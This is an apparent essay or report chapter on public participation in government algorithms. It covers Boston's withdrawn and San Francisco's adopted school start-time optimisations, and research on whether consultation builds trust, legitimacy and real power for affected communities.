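Three weeks before the vote, Boston Public Schools said it had engaged about 20,000 people. Its *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) shows that about half of that total was website views. The rest included 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered a survey, 1,660 people who filled in an online form, and just over 300 attendees across 17 events.

In the survey, people rated possible start times on a scale from 1 to 7. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but even parents at the same school disagreed. Disliking a 9:30 start did not mean a parent agreed to 7:15, and the published question did not cover how large a change a family could manage. Citizens for Public Schools, a group that opposed the plan, complained that the district never revealed the actual changes during 18 months of engagement (Citizens for Public Schools, 2018). Goodman also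 criticises the district for not showing families how the plan would change their children's schedules or letting them experiment with the model.

Once families knew their new times, about 100 people came to each of ten meetings in the week before the withdrawal, compared with an average of about 18 at the earlier events.

Boston is therefore good evidence that a large consultation can fail to prevent rejection. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the district had shown families a draft. Doing so would have taken little technical work, because the team could produce a new schedule in half an hour. The city council's president, Michelle Wu, wanted no school's start time to move by more than an hour in a year. The team could have run the algorithm with that limit and shown people how much it would reduce the savings and fairness.

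Goodman acknowledges that families might have rejected any version. But the district would then have learned this before the vote, and could have tried a smaller change or stopped.

### San Francisco's smaller changes

Two of the MIT researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later helped San Francisco's school district with the same problem. The district called Delarue in December 2020 and had chosen new times by April 2021, according to UVA Darden, the business school where he now works.

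| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with new times | 84% | 62% |
| Largest changes | 17 elementary schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
| Notice before the new school year | About nine months | Under three months |
| Estimated annual savings | Up to $15 million | $3 million to $5.5 million |
| Result | Withdrawn | Took effect |

The figures for San Francisco schools come from the district's announcement (SFUSD, 2021). The researchers simplified how they estimated bus costs so that a computer could produce a schedule in tens of seconds. They then built a spreadsheet in which officials could tick constraints and see good options. According to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the study of the project, this was the first time an American district had used optimisation to change its start times.

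Accounts differ on who took part in San Francisco. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026, *Let's Have a Conversation*) write that parents and principals were among the tools' users, and blame Boston's failure on people feeling excluded. But the study's summary and UVA Darden describe tools for policymakers. The district surveyed elementary school families in spring 2022, after they had lived with the new times for most of a year (SFUSD, 2022). San Francisco is clearer evidence that officials work faster when they can explore options themselves than it is that involving families prevents rejection.

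The district also had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later starts for older students by 2022, and schools had already abandoned their usual schedules during the pandemic. Families who answered the survey rated the new times 3.26 out of 5 on average, according to *Surprise?* (2023), a poster from Georgia Tech. The average was 3.41 for Asian families but 2.98 for African American families, just below neutral.

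### The case for speed

The strongest argument against delay is that it can hurt the people participation is meant to protect. Boston's plan would have raised the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. from 27 to 94 percent, so each year without it left about two thirds of them with early starts that doctors advise against. The plan would also have put about 54 percent of students in every major racial group in the popular slot between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old schedule, that slot was the most common one only among white students.

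In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito describes changing his mind about the protests. He was at the MIT Media Lab when he signed an article criticising the city's process. The researchers later showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, in a district where only about 15 percent of families were white. He came to believe that the new schedule was better overall, and that families who were happy with it had probably paid less attention. Kidney patients can also object to the ten years it took to agree on new allocation rules, because the old rules applied in the meantime.

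Officials can be wrong about what benefits a community. A group of civil rights lawyers and the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan, arguing that poorer parents have less flexible jobs and can't easily pay for childcare after a 1:15 dismissal. According to Citizens for Public Schools, they pointed out that two thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would get schedules extremely hard for families to manage. This is compatible with the district's 54 percent, which is based on start times for students of all ages, not childcare bills. Older students might also have disagreed about the benefits. When a youth programme surveyed about three dozen of them, all opposed the plan because a later finish would clash with jobs and with collecting younger siblings. The sample was tiny, though, and other students may have preferred the extra sleep.

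Neither side can claim to know what most poor families wanted. The argument for speed is much stronger when nobody disputes the benefit, as with a tool that gets an overdue payment to people who have asked for it. When people do dispute it, asking them is the way to find out whether they lose anything by waiting. In Boston, going ahead without showing families the changes also failed to save time. Almost all the city's schools now start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, according to the City of Boston, but that change came only years after the withdrawal.

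### The work participants do

The people who take part also give up their time. One of the December meetings in Boston lasted nearly three hours. If all ten meetings ran that long and about 100 people attended each, residents spent roughly 3,000 hours in them, about as long as staff used to spend planning the bus routes by hand. The district paid its staff for that work, but parents attended the evening meetings without pay.

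Paying participants helps, but the work can still be hard on them. An employee interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues expected AI design work to be emotionally harder for community members than for officials, because community members may have to dwell on harm the government has done to them. Long projects also lose people. About a third of participants left the food-matching study before the final session. Dropout can distort the results, because the people who remain may be those with the most free time.

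Organisers can save effort by continuing to work with the same group. Nava's *5 reasons to use participant advisory councils to test AI‑powered tools* recommends this, and says that members gave more useful feedback when they could try a working prototype. The article gives no costs, and Nava has an interest in the method because it sells design services to public agencies. Organisers recruit and teach a standing council only once, but they ask more of each member, and members may become less typical of their community as they learn how agency staff think.

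### If software becomes faster to build

AI tools that write code could make participation a larger share of a project's time, though direct measurements of this are hard to find. For example, if building takes 12 months and participation adds six, participation is a third of the total. If AI cuts building to three months and participation still takes six, its share rises to two thirds.

Faster building also weakens the argument that participation saves time. In the last row of the model's table, a team that can rebuild in three months finishes sooner on average by launching, failing and trying again. That may be fine for a photo-sorting app, but each failed attempt at a school schedule or a child welfare model disrupts people's lives, and they may not tolerate a second. When rebuilding is this fast, the case for participation has to rest on preventing harm and respecting people's right to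 a say.

AI may also shorten parts of the consultation. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a paper on school zoning, notes that people struggle to state their preferences before they have seen feasible options. It therefore develops faster methods that can redraw zones while people give feedback. Drossman and colleagues tested chatbots that propose school schedules and revise them in conversation. A chatbot found the user's best possible schedule 65 percent of the time over a full conversation, compared with 17 percent after a single exchange, which supports the idea that one survey is a poor way to learn what people want.

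The users, however, were also AI models. Each had a fixed set of preferences and discussed a simplified problem involving ten schools. None had to find childcare, persuade a neighbour or decide whether to trust the district. A chatbot could help a parent see within minutes how a later start would affect other schools, but the district would still need to give families time to talk to each other and to employers before they could say whether they could accept the result.

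## Whether participation makes AI systems more trusted and more legitimate

Supporters of participation hope that a family that helps to plan a new school schedule will accept it even if they dislike their start time, because somebody listened to them. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which compares guidance with practice, lists 16 organisations that encourage participation partly because they expect it to increase public understanding and trust. Experiments support a modest version of this claim, finding that people consider a decision somewhat fairer when ordinary citizens helped to make it, especially if officials followed the citizens' advice. But participation can only have this effect on people who hear about it, and a process can seem fair without giving participants any power.

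### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Procedural justice is the idea that people judge how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) argue in *Scaling Up?* that because fairness is a widely shared norm, people who think a process was fair may feel some moral obligation to accept the result, even if they opposed it. Voice, the chance to state one's case, is part of what makes a process fair. People may value voice even when it doesn't affect the decision, but Germann and colleagues expected it to matter less in that case.

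An online experiment tested this with 1,309 Irish adults. Respondents said whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then read an invented story in which the country made the opposite choice. In some versions, a panel of randomly chosen citizens had studied the question and made a recommendation. Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, each from 0 to 10. When parliament decided without a panel, the averages were about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for acceptance.

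| Change to the process | Perceived fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Panel whose advice decision-makers followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Panel whose advice they rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Letting everyone vote did more than adding a panel, and the gains came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. But the experiment can't fully explain why following the panel's advice mattered. Every respondent was on the losing side, so the panel had disagreed with them whenever decision-makers followed its advice and agreed with them whenever decision-makers rejected it. Some people may have accepted the decision more readily because fellow citizens had studied the question and reached the opposite conclusion, rather than because they thought the process was fair.

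*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a smaller randomised experiment with 181 people, in which everyone was again on the losing side. Seeing other people's experiences raised perceived legitimacy. Some participants remained doubtful because they didn't know whether anyone had seen their contribution, and one wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Another trusted the process when a proposal passed and questioned it when one failed, the reaction that fair procedures are supposed to prevent.

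### What people want from government algorithms

König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, ran two experiments with more than 3,000 people in Germany on algorithms that predicted burglaries or skin cancer. In each of ten rounds, respondents chose between two versions of an algorithm and no algorithm. The versions differed in cost, transparency, recall (the share of real cases they found) and stakeholder involvement. Stakeholders either had no involvement, gave their opinions or were "asked to give their consent".

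Involvement made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but asking for their consent did no better than asking for their opinions. Recall, the share of actual cases that an algorithm catches, mattered much more. In the burglary study, respondents valued basic transparency, meaning that the police understood the software's general logic, about as much as predicting 4.5 more burglaries in every 100. They valued involvement less than transparency, and König and colleagues conclude that people would give up both for "small effectiveness gains".

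Those gains may not be small. The burglary algorithms in the first study found only 5, 10 or 15 burglaries in 100, so finding 4.5 more would nearly double the lowest figure. Respondents also were not told about false positives. Police could raise recall just by flagging more streets, which the people living there might resent. The consent option leaves open what happens if stakeholders refuse, so respondents may not have read it as a veto. König and colleagues add that people whom an algorithm has harmed might answer differently from a national sample.

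A separate analysis of the second study's 2,661 participants found that their trust in the organisation using the algorithm influenced acceptance much more than the algorithm's performance did. If so, involving residents in designing one policing tool may do little to win over those who already distrust the police.

Protections in individual cases seem to matter too. Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, asked 1,213 American adults to judge proposals for using algorithms in government programmes. People were more accepting if those affected would get notice, an explanation, a possible hearing and a human in the process. Haim and Yogev had expected stakeholder engagement to help too, but they don't list it among the key components of public support. Horvath, James and colleagues, in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, found that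 accuracy, transparency and a right to appeal made people more willing to accept AI in decisions on permit applications. An appeal helps the person whose application the system gets wrong, who usually won't have had a place on a design panel.

### Participants and everyone else

People who spend days taking part in a panel may come away more confident. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* used the random selection of members for Lisbon's citizens' assembly as a natural experiment. Two full-day sessions increased members' political knowledge and their belief that government responds to people like them, but there was no evidence that members trusted institutions more.

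Involve, a British organisation that promotes participation, reports a gain in trust among members of a climate assembly in Westminster, though on a narrower question. The share who trusted the council to act on the assembly's recommendations rose from 52 to 73 percent, and the share who felt the council listened to them rose from 27 to 63 percent. A member could trust the council to act on the recommendations and still distrust it on everything else. The figures also compare members only before and after the assembly, without the comparison group that the Lisbon study had.

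People who don't sit on a panel only hear about it. In *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025) described a real panel to 2,992 people in Finland. Its 33 members had spent three days in 2021 commenting on the government's climate plans. Some respondents read that university researchers had organised the panel, that its members reflected the population, or that they had questioned experts. None of this raised overall trust in the panel. But people who learned how organisers had chosen the members were more likely to think the panel could represent diverse views and influence policy.

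Reading one of the panel's recommendations raised overall trust from about 5.2 to 5.6 out of 10. Himmelroos and colleagues' full model explains about 1.3 percent of the variation in trust, and the recommendation accounts for roughly half of that. This contradicts their claim that the effect is very large and accounts for over half of the variation. The recommendation was easy to like, since it supported lower prices for climate-friendly food and opposed raising the price of any other food. Some readers may have trusted the panel more simply because they agreed with the recommendation.

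An agency can't gain even this much trust from people who have never heard of its algorithm. In *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), only 8 percent of residents said they had heard of a public algorithm used by their local governments. If a panel's advice raised trust by a third of a point among only that 8 percent, average trust across the county would rise by less than 0.03 points out of 10. Compared with other residents, those who had dealt with a local agency were nearly three times more likely to have heard of such an algorithm, but their trust may well depend more on how the agency treated them than on a panel they read about.

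### Environmental decisions and office software

Much larger collections of evidence exist outside AI, but they measure different things. A German team including Jens Newig has turned hundreds of published case studies of environmental decisions into comparable data. Three people coded each case independently, according to *Participation improves environmental governance* by Jager, Challies and colleagues. The team studied 305 decisions in 22 Western democracies to see whether more participatory processes led to plans, agreements and permits with stronger environmental protection.

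Participation generally predicted stronger environmental protection, even after the researchers accounted for what the agency in charge had wanted. They looked separately at how intensively people communicated, how well the process represented different groups, and how far participants could shape the decision. Participants' power over the decision was the most stable predictor of strong protection. Intensive communication predicted better conservation, but not better protection of human health from pollution and similar hazards. *Pathways to Implementation*, which used 307 cases, also found stronger effects where participants had power over the decision.

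This is better evidence for sharing power than the German survey, because it concerns real decisions. But agencies may share power more readily where they expect agreement, and researchers may write up unusual cases more often than routine ones. The result also depended heavily on whether participants favoured environmental protection. A process in which residents knowingly chose jobs over a wetland would score badly, though it might have served them well. For AI, the findings suggest that giving participants power over decisions can change what gets built, but they don't measure whether the public trusts the result.

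Research on office software covers users' attitudes. Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and found that user participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It improved attitudes and behaviour, such as acceptance of a system, more than it improved productivity. They suggest that developers should get users psychologically involved to win acceptance, and draw on users' knowledge of the work to raise productivity.

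The users in such studies work with a system, like the call screeners in Allegheny County. A screener who dislikes the software can complain to a manager or ignore the score, and may come to find it useful after some training. The parents whom screeners investigate have no such relationship with the software, so it would be a mistake to expect the same gain in acceptance from them.

### Who should share power over a system

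Participation might be justified even if it had no effect on trust, on the grounds that people subject to a power should share in controlling it. A government algorithm exercises power when it sends an investigator to someone's home, and people often can't opt out, as König and colleagues point out. By this reasoning, they should have some control over the algorithm. Survey results can't refute this argument, but each step is open to question.

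It is hard to say who is subject to the power. A child welfare model affects the parents it flags, but also the endangered children it misses, who may never learn that it exists. The group also depends on what the agency chooses to predict, because a model that predicts hospital injuries will flag different families from one that predicts removals from the home. An agency could include everyone whom any of the options might plausibly affect. In Allegheny County that would mean nearly every family with children, and an elected council seems like the natural representative for a group that large.

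Another possibility is to give more say to people with more at stake. This seems right for parents whom the agency might investigate, who know things about investigations that other voters don't. But a parent who is hurting a child has a strong interest in a model that finds few cases, and the child can't come to the meeting. That is a reason to give parents a say over general rules but not over their own cases, and to include someone who speaks for children.

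The choice of spokespeople raises similar problems. In the Pittsburgh matching project, food pantry staff stood in for the people who eat the food, although the two groups' interests overlap only partly. Unlike a trade union representative, a panel chosen by lottery cannot be voted out for serving people badly, and Germann and colleagues note that such a panel has no formal duty to answer to anyone. But a lottery does bring in some people who would never stand for office.

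It is even harder to explain why 40 residents should outrank a council that thousands elected. Himmelroos and colleagues summarise an objection by the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that citizens and policymakers should not "blindly defer" to such panels. In her view, democracy requires the wider public to think a question through, and letting a panel do this for them is a shortcut. Other theorists reply that people can use a panel as a trusted source of information and still make up their own minds.

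Lafont's objection is strong against a panel that overrules elected representatives after they have debated a system in public. Many of the cases covered so far had no such debate. Detroit signed its first facial recognition contract without a council vote, and Amsterdam's elected council heard about the welfare model only shortly before the planned pilot. In such cases, a panel would be checking officials and vendors whom nobody elected to make the choice. It could reasonably have the power to delay a system until the council votes and gives its reasons.

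That still leaves minorities exposed, since a majority of voters may approve surveillance that falls mostly on other people. A veto would protect the affected group better than an advisory role would, but if its members disagree, some could deny the others a system they want. Individual rights enforceable in court avoid this problem, though they cover only harms that the law recognises.

### Participation without enforceable authority

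Maas and Inglés argued in 2024 that participation in AI lacks "teeth". In Pandey and Saxena's summary of the argument, developers usually decide whom to include, and participation on those terms is arbitrary power that looks like democracy. For example, a company that invites parents to a workshop out of goodwill can stop inviting them when they become inconvenient. Maas and Inglés therefore call for legal and institutional arrangements that give participants authority, and for different ownership of AI systems.

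Ownership gives a community more control than a legal right to comment. Te Hiku Media didn't need anyone's permission to withhold its own speech model. But most people can't own the systems that public agencies use on them, and a welfare office will still make decisions about claimants whoever owns the software. For public agencies' systems, a legal power to refuse or suspend a system is a more realistic way to give participants control.

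Sloane and colleagues (2022), among others, criticize participation washing, which lends legitimacy to decisions that the community had no power to contest. The survey experiments give this concern some support. In Ireland, people saw the process as slightly fairer when it included a panel, even if decision-makers rejected the panel's advice. In Germany, asking people for their opinions raised support as much as asking for their consent. An agency that cared only about public approval could conclude that it should consult people without sharing power over the decision.

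The same experiments suggest that an agency would gain little by consulting a panel and then rejecting its recommendation. Doing so had no detectable effect on whether people accepted the decision. But respondents read about the panel only once, and none of the experiments followed people who had given their own time to take part, seen an agency ignore them and then been invited again.

### Whether official records filter out dissent

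Pandey and Saxena argue that consultation often changes little, even when officials are sincere, because of how agencies record it. Agencies show that they are accountable by keeping records such as attendance figures, coded feedback and compliance reports, and somebody usually chooses the categories before the first meeting. A request to delete data sooner fits a category and can lead to a small change, but a demand not to build the system fits none of them, so it is left out of the record. They call this the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's work on how states simplify what they govern.

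They tested the idea on 22 documents: eight about Allegheny County's child welfare tool, seven about facial recognition in Detroit and seven about surveillance law in Oakland. For each document, they noted whether community members appeared in their own words, in paraphrase, as a number or not at all. They also examined how the text described people's input and the reasons for decisions, where that input appeared, and what was missing. They counted something as missing only if another source showed that people had said it. Allegheny County's FAQ, for example, mentions six meetings but nothing that anyone said at them.

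Close reading can show what a document leaves out, and the Allegheny example is convincing. But the broader claim that the inputs most likely to constrain an agency are "systematically absent from every official record" has several problems.

The main evidence of how Detroit's council handled residents' testimony is a news report by the radio station WDET. It quotes Tawana Petty's objection and a councillor's reasons for voting the other way. A journalist chose those quotations, so they can't show what the council's own minutes kept or left out.

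Some official records also include fundamental objections. Allegheny County's 2024 review recorded the discussion groups' objections to surveillance and spending, and Amsterdam published its welfare council's advice to stop. Both governments carried on, which suggests that lack of power hindered the critics more than the form of the records did.

Pandey and Saxena chose three American cases with organised opposition for their useful differences, not because they were typical. Two researchers coded the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not publish how often they had agreed. Pandey and Saxena accept that further work should use clearer rules, more coders and more documents. A stronger test would start from recordings of public meetings. One group of coders would judge how far each comment would restrict the agency, and another would check whether the comment reached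 the minutes. The theory would have good support if most requests about data storage reached the minutes but few demands to cancel did.

They say they would be proved wrong by a well-designed participatory method that gave a community real accountability over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such case. But this tests whether communities need legal power, not whether records filter dissent. An agency could keep perfect records of every objection and still give residents no power.

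Pandey and Saxena's practical advice is easier to accept than their theory. They argue that Oakland did better than the other two places because the law allowed refusal before any proposal came up, the reviewers were independent of the police, the police had to justify each technology, and review continued every year. One partial success can't show which of these conditions matters most. The power to refuse also belongs to Oakland's elected council, not to the residents who review proposals. Pandey and Saxena also want agencies to publish demands not to deploy a system. This is hard to reconcile with their view that better documentation tends to filter dissent more efficiently, but it would at least make ignored objections easier for journalists and courts to find.

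They also claim that asking people to speak and never answering them is itself harmful, because it wears down their sense that they can act politically. The evidence is thin, mainly Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted" after years of organising. Still, the claim fits what some participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* said about not knowing whether anyone had seen their contribution. An agency could address the problem at little expense by replying to each objection, including the ones it rejects.

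### When distrust is the right response

Distrust of government's use of AI may be reasonable, though agencies tend to treat it as a problem to solve. In the experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people trusted government less after reading about structural risks in its use of AI. If the risks are real, those people became better informed. One statement used to measure trust was that government can be trusted "to always act in the best interests of its citizens", and someone who disagrees with that may simply be realistic.

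High approval can be more worrying than low approval, because people may approve of a system that performs poorly. König and colleagues showed some respondents algorithms that found 5 to 15 percent of cases, and others algorithms that found 85 to 95 percent. The first group was no more likely to reject the algorithms than the second. People compared the options in front of them and had no independent standard for what was good enough, so officials could make a poor system look effective by presenting it next to a worse one.

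Distrust is reasonable when an agency won't publish its error rates, when people can't appeal, or when nobody outside the agency can stop the system. It is also reasonable when an agency has recently done serious harm with similar technology, as the Dutch government had before Amsterdam built its welfare model. Holding a workshop doesn't change any of this. People who leave one trusting the system more have probably been misled if the agency has published nothing and given nobody a right to appeal.

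Some organisations that encourage participation describe a better aim, which is to help people judge how much trust a system deserves. Researchers could test whether a participatory process does this by running it on a reliable system and on one with a serious hidden fault. Participants' trust should rise for the first and fall for the second. If it rose for both, the process would be increasing trust whether or not the system deserved it.

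Distrust of an algorithm can also be harmful if the alternative is no better, as with Amsterdam's biased caseworkers. People who reject an algorithm need to ask the same questions about whatever makes the decisions instead.
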